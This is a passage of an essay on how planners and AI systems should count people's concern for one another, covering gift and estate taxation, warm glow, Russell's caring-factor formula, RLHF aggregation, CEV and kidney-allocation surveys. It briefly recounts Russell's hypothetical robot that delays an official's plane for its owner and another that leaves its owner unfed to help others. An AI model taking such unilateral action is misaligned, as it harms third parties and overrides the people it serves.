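If a parent cares very little about the child, counting that concern barely changes the subsidy. At a weight of 0.1, the subsidy is 90 per cent if the concern is left out and 91 per cent if it is counted. Either way, some subsidy is justified as long as parents care less about their children than about themselves. For parents who care more about their children, leaving out the concern turns the subsidy into a tax.

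The treatments also differ when parent and child start out equally rich. If each has $75, a parent with a weight of 0.5 gives nothing, and a planner who adds private utilities would leave the split unchanged. A planner who adds overall utilities would still prefer $60 for the parent and $90 for the child, and so would take $15 from the parent because the parent cares about the child.

Unlike correcting an ordinary externality such as pollution, subsidising the gift can't leave everyone better off, even if the winners compensate the losers. Kaplow acknowledges that the parent's choice is already Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody losing. In the example, the parent's overall utility is about 6.56 without a subsidy and 6.34 with the two-thirds subsidy and its tax, even though the child has $40 more. An analyst looking only for potential Pareto improvements would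 have no reason to subsidise the gift. The case for the subsidy depends on the planner being willing to make the parent worse off to raise the total, and when the total consists of overall utilities, the parent's love for the child is part of the justification.

In *Should Gift Giving Be Subsidized?*, Chami and Fullenkamp raise the different objection that Kaplow and others assume complete information. Charity often serves as a kind of insurance, and people who expect help may take more risks. A model without uncertainty leaves this out.

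### Bequests from rich and poor parents

In Kaplow's model, donors differ from recipients but not much from one another. Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning asked how a government should treat bequests when some parents earn far more than others. The government can't observe how productive people are, so if it takes too much from high earners, they will choose to earn less.

In *Progressive Estate Taxation*, Farhi and Werning (2010) model a planner who counts each child twice, once through the parent, at the parent's own weight A, and again directly, at a further weight d. They find that the government should subsidise every bequest at the margin and that the marginal subsidy should be smaller for larger bequests.

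The planner can change how a family divides its money between parent and child without changing anyone's reason to work, as long as each parent's overall utility stays fixed. If the child gains one unit of utility, the planner can take A units of private utility from the parent, where A is the weight the parent puts on the child's utility. Starting from the division parents would choose themselves, a small shift toward the child costs almost nothing and benefits the child, whom the planner counts directly, so a subsidy is worthwhile. But a unit of utility costs more to provide to a rich child than to a poor one, so the planner subsidizes rich parents' gifts at a lower rate. With logarithmic utility, the subsidy on each dollar is inversely proportional to the parent's own consumption. If a parent who consumes $40,000 a year gets 20 cents for every dollar left to a child, one who consumes $80,000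 gets 10 cents.

If d is zero, children count only through their parents, like the seabirds in Alaska, and the subsidy disappears. A planner who adds private utilities gives the child a total weight of 1, so d is 1 − A. The subsidies therefore remain, and are still progressive, as long as A is below 1. If A is above 1, d is negative, and the planner would tax bequests, at higher rates for parents who consume less.

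Farhi and Werning also ask what to do if the law rules out subsidies. The best policy then has no tax up to an exemption level and a progressive tax above it, which is much closer to the estate taxes governments levy.

These results assume that all parents are equally altruistic. Farhi and Werning (2013), in *Estate Taxation with Altruism Heterogeneity*, let parents differ and find that almost any policy can be best, from positive taxes to subsidies. The best policy depends on the redistributive aims implied by the choice of utility scale. The scale matters for the parent with $150, as it did for Dev's place on the music course. If the parent's weights must add up to 1, the parent still gives $50, but the planner's total becomes ⅔ ln(150 − g) + 4/3 ln(g), so the best gift rises from $90 to $100 and the best subsidy from 67 to 75 per cent. When some parents are devoted and others indifferent,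 the scale also determines how much the planner favours one kind of family over the other.

A subsidy for giving does not help a child whose parents have nothing to give. *A Theory of Optimal Inheritance Taxation* (2013) finds that if a planner cares most about people who inherit little or nothing, the best tax on inheritances might be 50 to 60 per cent, on realistic assumptions for France and the United States. The result requires that bequests be concentrated in few hands and respond little to the tax.

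### Charity and warm glow

Kaplow thinks that the same reasoning covers gifts to strangers. In *Optimal Income Taxation and Charitable Giving*, Kaplow (2024) reports that Americans give about half a trillion dollars a year to charity. He argues that the best subsidy equals the net benefit that a donated dollar brings to people other than the donor. That benefit can be smaller than it looks, since recipients of charity may work less and pay less tax. In his basic case, it does not matter that the subsidy costs revenue or goes mostly to the rich, because the government can adjust income tax rates to offset both. The remaining question is whether a rich person should face a different price for giving away a million dollars than for spending it on a yacht.

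Donors to charity often seem to want something besides the good their money does. Many people divide small donations among several charities, although someone who cared only about results would normally give everything to the charity that would do the most good with it. Economists explain this by the "warm glow" people get from giving. In Kaplow's simple model, warm glow leaves the formula 1/(1 + A) unchanged, because donors overlook the recipient's own gain whatever their motive. But when less of people's giving comes from concern for the recipient, A is lower and the subsidy should be higher.

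In *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods*, Peter Diamond (2006) works out the best policy both with and without warm glow in social welfare. His model has high earners, low earners and a public good, such as a museum, that taxes or donations can pay for. As in Farhi and Werning's model, heavy taxes might drive skilled people into easier, worse-paid jobs. Subsidising donations makes such a move less attractive, because a high earner who moved would donate less and so have a little less of the public good and less warm glow to enjoy. The government can therefore collect more from high earners without driving them into those jobs.

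Diamond finds that subsidised donations from high earners are a better way to pay for the museum than taxes, whether or not warm glow counts as welfare, because this advantage comes from how people behave. But if warm glow doesn't count, the government shouldn't subsidise low earners' donations at all. If it does count, a subsidy can be worthwhile because low earners enjoy giving too, and their rate may be almost as high as the one for high earners.

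The best size of the museum also changes. Suppose the government pays 40 cents of every dollar that high earners donate, and a dollar they spend on themselves is worth half as much to society as a dollar of tax revenue. If warm glow doesn't count, another dollar's worth of museum costs society about 70 cents, which is the government's 40 plus half of the donors' 60 (ignoring an adjustment for what low earners give without a subsidy). If warm glow does count, and is most of the reason people give, the donors get their 60 cents' worth from it, so the cost to society is only about 40 cents and the museum should be larger.

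Diamond was assuming that fundraising is free, which he called very inaccurate. He warned against drawing policy recommendations from the model.

### Should warm glow count?

Suppose a city stops spending $1 million of tax money on its museum, and 10,000 donors replace every dollar. The museum stays the same, each donor gets a warm glow worth $20, and fundraising costs $150,000. The change brings a net gain of $50,000 if warm glow counts and a loss of $150,000 if it does not.

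The one clear argument Diamond sees for counting warm glow is that people act on this preference, and a planner should respect the preferences people act on. He gives three kinds of argument against counting it.

One reason to leave out the donors' warm glow is practical. People who campaigned for the museum's public funding may have felt a warm glow too, which the change takes away. If an analyst counts only the donors' satisfaction, the change looks better than it is. Diamond thinks that, for now, leaving out all such feelings may be more accurate than counting some of them.

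Another concerns psychology. Warm glow depends on the setting, and it might fade if donors realised that the government had cut the museum's budget to give them the pleasure of rescuing it. James Andreoni's *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* lists social pressure and guilt among the motives for giving. Suppose a man loses 10 units of utility when a collector knocks on his door and recovers 7 by donating. Giving leaves him better off than refusing, but he would have preferred not to be asked, so a subsidy that brought more collectors to his door would harm him.

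Diamond takes the philosophical argument from Peter Hammond, who applied it to altruism. A social welfare function already includes other people's benefit from the museum, so adding the donor's pleasure in that benefit counts the benefit twice. This is a good argument against counting the parent's detached concern for the child, which Ng would leave out for the same reason. It is weaker against counting warm glow, which only the giver feels.

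Kaplow's 1994 footnote contains the best reply on behalf of respecting all preferences. He writes that satisfaction from altruism is "arguably at least as virtuous as ordinary selfish pleasure". A planner who leaves out that satisfaction still counts a rich man's pleasure in his yacht. If the man would enjoy giving the money away even more, the planner treats the gift as a sacrifice. The planner would also tax the most devoted parents to protect them from a loss they don't feel.

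This reply does not answer Diamond's practical objection, since warm glow would still have to be measured. *Rebate versus Matching, Again (2026)* reports an experiment that compared two ways of making donations cheaper, refunding part of the gift and adding to it. The researchers estimated a warm-glow parameter, which is zero if donors care only about what the charity receives and rises as they care more about the size of their own contribution. Estimates from earlier studies averaged 0.511. The new estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.164 to 0.501, which includes both zero and values close to the earlier average. Donors might also feel a warm glow about the whole sum, including the part someone else added, which this parameter would miss. A subsidy rate based on such an uncertain estimate would be little better than a guess.

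### Consumers with a conscience

For some moral motives, the tax is the same whether or not the motive is counted. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, study people who buy polluting goods and want to do the right thing. Each consumer judges a buying rule by what would happen if a certain share of other people also followed it, and that share is her degree of morality.

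Suppose a flight does $40 of environmental damage, spread over the whole population, and every consumer has a degree of morality of 0.25. A passenger who knows about the damage, but not what the government does with the tax, counts a quarter of the damage, or $10, against the flight. A $30 tax then makes her take the full $40 into account. If she knows that the government returns the revenue to everyone, the best tax is $40, because the returned revenue offsets the damage and her concern for others no longer affects her choice.

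Fosgerau and Weibull's planner counts the moral part of people's utility, but these taxes would be the same if the planner counted only ordinary utility. When everyone is equally moral, everyone follows the same rule in equilibrium. Imagining that others adopt one's own rule then changes nothing, so each person's moral utility equals their ordinary utility. The passengers' conscience affects the tax only by changing what they buy. If passengers differ in morality and don't know that the revenue comes back to them, they follow different rules, and no single tax gets all of them to fly only when the flight is worth its full cost.

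## An AI assistant serving people who care about one another

Kaplow preferred a subsidy to a compulsory transfer because a government does not know who cares about whom. An AI assistant that reads its users' messages, calendars and bank statements might have a good idea of this, and its designers would have to decide what it should do with that knowledge.

If an assistant serves only Daniel and he asks it to book a taxi for his neighbour Chloe, his concern for her is a reason to book it, and the assistant doesn't have to add up anyone's welfare. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned when its goals match its operator's, and socially aligned when its goals also take account of the welfare of everyone it affects. Double counting becomes possible only with social alignment, where the total includes Chloe's welfare as well as Daniel's.

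### Russell's proposal

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. He defines a preference as the choice you would make between two lives you might lead if you could watch a fully detailed film of each. Preferences in this sense cover everything a person might care about, including other people's lives.

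Russell first considers a robot, Robbie, that is loyal only to its owner, Harriet. She has agreed to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her anniversary dinner, so Robbie arranges for the secretary-general's plane to be delayed. Russell doubts that laws could contain such a robot, because a clever enough machine would find ways round them. He concludes that Robbie must consider other people too, and suggests maximising the sum of everyone's utilities with equal weights.

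For two people, Alice and Bob, he writes

U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B and U_B = w_B + C_BA w_A.

Here w is a person's "intrinsic well-being", which covers things like shelter, warmth and safety, and C is a "caring factor". This is the linear formula for overall utility with different letters. Robbie adds U_A and U_B, so he has to know how much each person cares about the other as well as how each is doing.

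Russell says that if Alice is selfish and Bob is kind, Robbie will protect Bob from the worst of Alice's greed but will usually leave him with less than her. Some readers may find this unfair, since Bob gets less only because he is nicer. Russell replies that Bob would be at peace with it and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, because it would make him less happy overall. This is easier to believe if Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

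The reply does not follow from his formula. At the division with the highest total, moving one more dollar from Alice to Bob leaves the total almost unchanged. Alice is selfish, so she loses by it, and Bob must gain about as much as she loses. In the example of the parent's gift, with $150 to divide and a caring factor of 0.5, Robbie gives Alice $90 and Bob $60. Bob would have chosen $50 for her and $100 for himself, and he would prefer even an equal split to Robbie's. A father who cares about his daughter one and a half times as much as about himself would also give her less than Robbie does, $90 instead of about $107. Bob could resist such a transfer only in the extreme case where the best division already gave Alice everything. So he can object to Robbie's division without resenting Alice.

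When a caring factor is negative, Russell would leave out the hostile preference, as Harsanyi's 1977 essay does. He calls this putting a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". In one passage he describes Harsanyi as ignoring the preferences of people who wish others harm, though the essay excluded only those people's hostile preferences. Harsanyi's later rule would set every caring factor in Russell's formula to zero.

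Russell also relies on Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, but points out that it assumes everyone has the same beliefs about the world. He and his colleagues Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai studied what happens when beliefs differ. Each person's weight has to change over time, in proportion to how well that person's predictions turn out. Suppose one child is sure it will rain and wants to go to the cinema, and the other is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. Both are happy with a plan to go to the cinema if it rains and the beach if it's sunny. The child who was wrong about the weather loses the outing they wanted, regardless of who loves that child.

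Russell thinks envy and pride are much more common than sadism. He gives Alice an envy coefficient E, which applies to how far Bob is ahead of her, and a pride coefficient P, which applies to how far she is ahead of him. Her utility becomes

U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B)
= (1 + E + P) w_A + (C_AB − E − P) w_B.

Envy and pride therefore reduce the weight on Bob's well-being exactly as malice would. They also raise the weight on Alice's own well-being above 1. If she has an envy coefficient of 0.5 and no affection for Bob, and Bob is selfish, their utilities sum to 1.5w_A + 0.5w_B. A robot that added these utilities without adjustment would treat her well-being as three times as important as his because she envies him.

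Russell is inclined to give envy and pride little or no weight, but he notes that they are hard to separate from caring and that people may need their positive forms, such as self-respect.

Russell has kept to the general approach since. In a later book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he repeats the three principles about realising preferences, uncertainty and learning from behaviour. Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell thought one of his magazine essays gave a straw-man picture of what alignment means to the people working on it. Russell had already rejected the idea that engineers should put a set of values into machines in *Human Compatible*.

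### Inflation

Suppose a residents' association uses an assistant to allocate free evenings in a shared workshop. Asha and Ben each give the other's private utility a weight of 0.5, and nobody is close to Chloe. The last free evening is worth 10 to Asha and 14 to Chloe.

If the assistant adds overall utilities, as Robbie would, giving Asha the evening counts for 15, because it is worth 10 to her and 5 to Ben. Giving it to Chloe counts for 14, so Asha gets it, although Chloe would benefit 40 per cent more than Asha. Counting Ben's 5 gives Asha an effective weight of 1.5, so Chloe would need a benefit of more than 15 to get the evening.

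An AI system could repeat the music course case on a scale that no town could. Suppose 100 million users each give a famous singer's well-being one millionth of the weight they give their own. Their concern raises the singer's effective weight from 1 to 101, so a benefit worth 1 to her counts for more than a benefit worth 100 to someone nobody has heard of. Software might infer such slight concern from what people play and whom they follow, though no official could collect it.

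The rule also rewards displays of affection. If Asha and Ben convinced the assistant that each loved the other as much as themselves, their weights would rise from 1.5 to 2. An assistant that learns from behaviour could mistake staged affection, such as frequent exchanges of gifts, for real affection.

On Ng's view, Asha should win if Ben's 5 units are pleasure he will feel, and Chloe should win by 14 to 10 if they are detached concern. The assistant therefore needs to know both the kind and the strength of Ben's concern.

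### Erasure

One remedy for inflation is to rescale each person's utility so that its weights add up to 1, which gives every user one equal vote. Asha then gets two-thirds of a vote from herself and one-third from Ben, for an effective weight of 1, so Chloe gets the evening by 14 to 10.

Then Daniel moves in. He is fond of Chloe, who gives him no thought. On the rescaled measure, he puts two-thirds of his weight on himself and one-third on her. The following week's free evening is worth 6 to Chloe and 10 to Daniel. If she gets it, the total is 6 for her plus ⅓ × 6, or 2, for him, which makes 8. If he gets it, the total is ⅔ × 10, or about 6.67, so the total is higher if the evening goes to Chloe.

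If Daniel had been selfish, he would have won the evening by 10 to 6. He would still prefer to have it, since his own rescaled utility is 6.67 if he gets the evening and only 2 if she does. But because he cares about her, the assistant has given his interests half the effective weight of hers, and so it gives her the evening against his preference.

The loss grows with the number of people someone cares about. If a woman gives ten other people each half the weight she gives herself, her weights add up to 6 before rescaling, so she ends up with one-sixth of a vote for her own life. If everyone she cares about is also a user, the other five-sixths goes to them. Selfish people keep a full vote for themselves and gain more weight when others care about them.

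Designers could introduce this by accident. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* says the obvious method is to agree on a way of normalising everyone's utilities and then add them. Russell gives the example of a common scale with immediate death at 0 and a maximally happy life at 1. The result depends on what happens to Chloe at the two ends of Daniel's scale. If her life is the same at both ends, his own life keeps a coefficient of 1 and hers gets 0.5. If the scale runs from both doing as badly as possible to both doing as well as possible, the coefficients become two-thirds and one-third. Two programmers could each say they had put everyone on the same scale, but the one using the first version would give the evening to Daniel, by 10 to 9, and the one using the second would give it to Chloe, by 8 to 6.67.

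### What choices cannot show

To avoid both errors, the assistant has to know Daniel's private utility as well as his overall utility, and it can't learn both just by watching him choose. His shopping shows nothing about Chloe, just as Elena's showed nothing about Dev. A choice that affects them both shows only how he ranks the outcomes overall, and that ranking is the same whether an engineer writes it as v_D + 0.5v_C or as ⅔v_D + ⅓v_C.

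Models that allow for mistakes do not solve this problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If an engineer doubles all of Daniel's utilities and halves his β, the model predicts the same choices. So the engineer can infer from Daniel's choices how strong each of his preferences is relative to his others, but not how strong they are compared with Chloe's.

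The same choice can also have different motives. If Daniel gives up a Saturday to drive Chloe to hospital, he may want her to get well, he may enjoy her company, or he may dread the guilt of refusing. Her company and his relief from guilt are part of his own life, so they belong in v_D. Only his wish for her recovery is a preference about her life.

In Russell's formula, a woman's utility depends on her own wellbeing, w_A, and Bob's, w_B. If Alice has a caring factor of 0.8 and an envy coefficient of 0.2, her utility is 1.2w_A + 0.6w_B. Another woman with a caring factor of 0.5 and no envy has the utility w_A + 0.5w_B. Alice's formula is the other woman's multiplied by 1.2, so the two would make the same choice in every situation the formula covers. But a robot that removed envy from their preferences would have to use a caring factor of 0.8 for Alice and 0.5 for the other woman.

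Direct questions can do better. Russell suggests time as a common currency, since everyone has roughly the same amount of it. The assistant could put these questions to Daniel:

- How many hours of your time would you give up to have the evening, ignoring any effect on others? This is Bergstrom's survey question with hours in place of money. Suppose Daniel says ten and Chloe, asked the same about herself, says six.
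- How many hours would you give up so that Chloe could have it, if you would never find out what became of it? If he says three, his detached concern for her is 3/6, or 0.5.
- How many would you give up if she would tell you all about it afterwards? If he now says four, the extra hour is probably pleasure he expects to feel.

These answers are comparable only if an hour is worth the same to both people. A person with two jobs would offer fewer hours for the same benefit.

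The assistant needs a different question to detect envy. Russell notes that people usually envy what they can see, such as status and possessions, so the assistant could ask Alice what she would give up to spare Bob a pain that nobody else will ever know about. With the figures above, the envious Alice would show a caring factor of 0.8 for Bob's hidden benefits and 0.5 for his visible ones, while the other woman would show 0.5 for both.

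People may stop answering honestly once they learn how the assistant uses their replies. If it rescales utilities so that everyone gets one vote, Daniel does better by denying that he cares about Chloe. If it adds utilities without rescaling, Asha and Ben do better by exaggerating.

### Three kinds of preference and the raters' answers

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that debates about aggregation go wrong because people mix up three kinds of preference. Welfare preferences, which correspond to v_i, are self-regarding preferences about outcomes that affect one's own welfare. All-things-considered preferences are about what is good overall, including social and moral considerations. They cover everything in U_i as well as moral views, including those Dworkin called external. Elicited preferences are whatever answers a training method collects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Harsanyi's theorem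 applies most intuitively to welfare preferences.

Companies that build chatbots mostly work with elicited preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to predict the raters' picks, and train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The method assumes that everyone's answers reflect a single true reward function and that any differences are noise.

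When raters really disagree, the training still merges their answers into one score. Conitzer, Russell and colleagues call this an opaque or flawed way of aggregating preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this merging is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to how high each voter ranks it. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the same ballots make C the winner under a Borda count, A under instant run-off voting and B under the ranked pairs method.

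A ranking does not record how much anything matters to the voter. Suppose ten people compare two replies that differ only in one joke. Six gain 1 unit of welfare each from the joke, and the other four lose 10 each. The reply with the joke wins six votes to four, although the joke lowers total welfare by 34. Voting does not remove inflation either. If the residents voted on the workshop, Asha and Ben would outvote Chloe two to one, no matter how much more she would gain.

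Raters often judge something other than their own welfare, such as which reply follows the user's request better or which is less harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The total of these answers may track users' immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out what they think is right once they consider the law and the authors. In another of their examples, most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes. A chatbot trained on those ratings would harm people whose welfare the ratings never measured, and the ratings would not reflect anyone's considered view of what is good overall.

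Removing other-regarding preferences from such data would make it useless for some purposes. A rater who marks a reply as cruel is usually thinking of somebody else, so a filter that kept only self-regarding answers would delete most of what the developers had learned about harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would treat the answers as evidence about a standard, such as harmlessness. On that approach, if a thousand raters say that a reply would humiliate Chloe, they are all reporting the same harm, which does not count for more because many people reported it.

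Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest procedures other than adding up preferences. Copyright holders might be able to veto copying of their work. Developers might choose raters from the groups a reply could hurt, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. In the long run, the researchers want the people affected by each AI system to agree on standards for its role. A good assistant, for example, might try to calm an angry user who wanted to hurt someone, and refuse to help.

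Standards of this kind would stop Robbie from delaying the plane, but they give less guidance about the workshop. The residents could agree that the assistant should be fair to all of them and still disagree about whether fairness requires it to count Ben's wish for Asha to have the evening.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Under some proposals, an AI would act on what people would want after reflection, instead of what they want now. The best-known is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Roughly, a very capable AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up together for longer. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. The extrapolated wishes would also govern how the AI did the extrapolating. Russell says the idea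 broadly resembles his first principle.

Extrapolation would change the caring factors. People whose hatred rests on false beliefs would stop hating, and Asha and Ben might find they cared more about Chloe once they knew her. But the AI would still have to decide how to add the new factors, however carefully it worked them out. Daniel would presumably still be fond of Chloe after reflection, and he would still lose the evening if the AI rescaled his utility.

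Yudkowsky's clause about procedure offers one possible solution. On reflection, Daniel might want the AI to count his own life fully when it compares him with other people, whatever he feels for them. If everyone wanted that, the AI would add up people's private utilities. But if Asha and Ben sincerely thought that an evening that pleased two people should be chosen over one that pleased only Chloe, there would be no agreed procedure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is far from clear how to put ideas like this into practice.

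One commenter on the forum post asks whether the proposal is about altruism or bargaining. One agent might want 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another might want 90 per cent turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of getting its way. A machine that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities might choose paperclips for certain, leaving the second agent worse off than if it had fought. A coin toss would give each a 50 per cent chance. Another commenter objects to a rule that nobody may end up worse off than without the AI, because it would give a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave the right to continue.

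Bargaining has an advantage here because some bargaining rules do not depend on how anyone's utility is scaled. The best-known one, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal with the highest product of everyone's gains compared with no deal. Multiplying Daniel's utility by any positive number does not change which deal the rule picks.

Choosing the odds that maximise the product of two people's gains still penalises kindness. Suppose Chloe and Daniel bargain over the odds of a lottery for the evening, which is worth 6 to her and 10 to him. If Daniel were selfish and had a chance p of winning, his gain would be 10p and hers would be 6(1 − p), and the product would be highest at even odds. But he gives her gain half the weight of his own, so his gain is 10p + 3(1 − p), and the product is highest when p is 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

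Bargaining over overall utilities also inflates the claims of people whom others care about. When Asha and Chloe compete for the evening, which is worth 10 to Asha and 14 to Chloe, Ben gains 5 if Asha wins. If q is Asha's chance of winning, the three expected gains are 10q, 5q and 14(1 − q), and their product is highest when q is two-thirds. Without Ben, Asha and Chloe would each have an even chance. Bargaining therefore removes the problem of scales but does not settle whose affection should count.

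### The designs side by side

Apart from extrapolation and bargaining, designers have four main options. They can add up all preferences, exclude all other-regarding ones, exclude only malicious ones, or add up private utilities and use people's altruism only for beings the sum would otherwise miss. Russell proposes adding up all preferences except malicious ones, though he has doubts about envy and pride.

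Two more cases help to separate them. In one, an evening is worth 14 to Chloe and 10 to Gita, nobody is fond of either, and a hostile neighbour gives Chloe's private utility a weight of −0.5. In the other, the association could save a pond full of frogs, but Chloe would lose the evening worth 14 to her. Ten residents would each give up 2 units of private utility for the frogs' sake.

| Design | Asha (10) or Chloe (14) | Daniel (10) or Chloe (6) | Gita (10) or Chloe (14), with the hostile neighbour | Frogs |
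|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything, own life fixed at 1 | Asha, 15 to 14 | Daniel, 10 to 9 | Gita, 10 to 7 | Saved, 20 to 14 |
| Add everything, one equal vote each | Chloe, 14 to 10 | Chloe, 8 to 6.67 | Gita, 10 to 9.3 | Count, but their admirers' own lives count for less |
| Remove only malice | Depends on the scale, as above | Depends on the scale, as above | Chloe, 14 to 10 | Depends on the scale, as above |
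| Remove all other-regarding preferences | Chloe, 14 to 10 | Daniel, 10 to 6 | Chloe, 14 to 10 | Count for nothing |
| Add private utilities, with altruism only for those not counted | Chloe, 14 to 10 | Daniel, 10 to 6 | Chloe, 14 to 10 | Saved, 20 to 14 |

Excluding only malicious preferences protects Chloe from her neighbour but doesn't prevent inflation or erasure, which come from affection. Excluding all preferences about others' lives gets the human cases right if the aim is to give each person's life the same weight, but it gives the frogs no weight.

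The last design avoids both results, but it has drawbacks. A resident who loves frogs gets full weight for her own life and also a say about the pond, while one who cares only about himself gets weight only for his own life. The frogs' weight also depends on how many people like them. Russell accepts this, because he thinks a machine should give animals as much weight as people give them. He warns that giving every animal the same weight as a human would be catastrophic, since there are about fifty thousand Antarctic krill for each human. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for animals and small children instead. When a child is involved, the assistant needs to know what is good for the child, and a parent's answer may also reflect how much the parent wants it.

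Adding only private utilities can make the assistant refuse something everybody wants, as with Carla and Elena's plan to help Dev. This need not happen if people can still use their own shares as they like. The assistant would count private utilities when dividing evenings among the residents, and follow a resident's overall utility when acting on that resident's instructions. Ben could then give his own evening to Asha, and Chloe would lose nothing. Daniel could give his to Chloe, though he would probably keep it, since keeping it is worth 10 to him and her having it is worth only 3 to him. Carla might want to give only if Elena did too, and an assistant could easily hold their pledges until both had agreed.

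A designer who accepted the condition in the 2026 paper *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* would still have to choose between the designs. The paper allows concern for others to change the weights on people's lives, and in the human cases every row of the table amounts to a set of such weights. Asha's weight, for example, is 1.5 in the first row and 1 in the second.

A company that sells assistants may not want equal weights. In another of Russell's stories, Harriet comes home hungry and asks Robbie for dinner. He tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell thinks Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him. He adds that society may have to compensate her if it wants Robbie's help for other people. If the workshop's assistant were loyal in proportion to payment,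 a resident who paid a higher subscription would gain effective weight whether or not anyone cared about her.

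## Kidney allocation by survey: algorithms trained on opinions about strangers

Every resident who shares the workshop either wants the free evenings or could be fond of someone who does. Researchers have also trained algorithms on the preferences of people with no personal connection to the outcome. They ask volunteers which of two fictional strangers should get a kidney, fit a mathematical model to the answers, and use it to decide which patients an algorithm should favour.

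### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange serves patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Two such patients can swap donors if each is compatible with the other's donor, and some swaps involve three or more patient-donor pairs. Often several sets of swaps would produce the same number of transplants. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The type-A patient can swap with either type-B patient but not both, so one type-B patient goes without a transplant.

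In the United States, a committee sets the weights that rank possible transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether ordinary people's moral judgements could supply the weights. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

The researchers asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought" to take into account and four that it ought not to. Eighty answers favoured using age and 10 opposed it. The question had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised the number. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). Dependents (18 to 5) and criminal record (9 to 4) were much less popular. They kept only the top three attributes.

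They then showed 289 other people eight fictional patients, who covered every combination of age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Each respondent chose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs. Respondents picked the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4 per cent.

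To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient i a score p_i such that

probability that a respondent picks i over j = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

The top patient's score was 1, the runner-up's (30, rare drinking, cancer) was 0.236, and the lowest was 0.003. The formula predicts that about 81 per cent of respondents would pick the top patient over the runner-up. The scores measure how widely people agree, not how much is at stake, so the researchers point out that a score four times as high does not make saving the top patient four times as important.

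The algorithm therefore uses the scores only to break ties. It finds the largest possible number of transplants and then, among the sets of swaps that reach this number, picks the one with the highest total score. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, however, the highest-scoring patient type found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring one. Almost all the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Evenly spaced scores in the same order gave nearly the same results, so the size of the gaps between scores made little difference in these simulations.

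Freedman and colleagues called this a proof of concept and did not recommend using the weights. They thought patients, donors and hospital staff should help set the weights for a real exchange.

A single set of scores always ranks the same patient type first, even though some respondents disagreed. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) instead estimates how much the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary between respondents. Each time a new patient-donor pair joins the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws one set of weights at random from that spread and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. On a scale where 1 is the best of eight places, the typical recipient ranked 3.24 in the drawn orderings, compared with 3.66 under the single set of scores and 4.06 without any priorities. Part of that advantage is built in, because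 the measure uses the same draws as the algorithm.

### Forty million choices about driverless cars

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who reported the results in Nature in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

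Visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Visitors also tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status, and spared dogs more often than criminals. Critics doubted that a car should act on such preferences, no matter how many people shared them. The visitors had chosen to take part, so they were not a representative sample of any country.

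### Interests, votes or evidence

In Dworkin's terms, all these answers are external preferences, because they concern what other people should get. A planner who excluded external preferences would have to discard all 8,092 choices in the kidney survey, leaving only the patients' own interest in living, which the survey did not measure.

Whether this is the right conclusion depends on what the answers are for. They could be treated as interests, so that a respondent is better off when the algorithm picks the patient they favoured. Freedman's follow-up does this when it uses a recipient's rank as a stand-in for "individual welfare". But respondents in the kidney survey were paid a dollar to judge fictional patients, and even if the patients had been real, most respondents would never have learned who got the kidney. At most they have what Ng called "concerning", and it seems odd to weigh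 satisfying it against a patient's need for a kidney. Dworkin's objection applies in full, because a patient's chances would depend on how many strangers approve of people like them.

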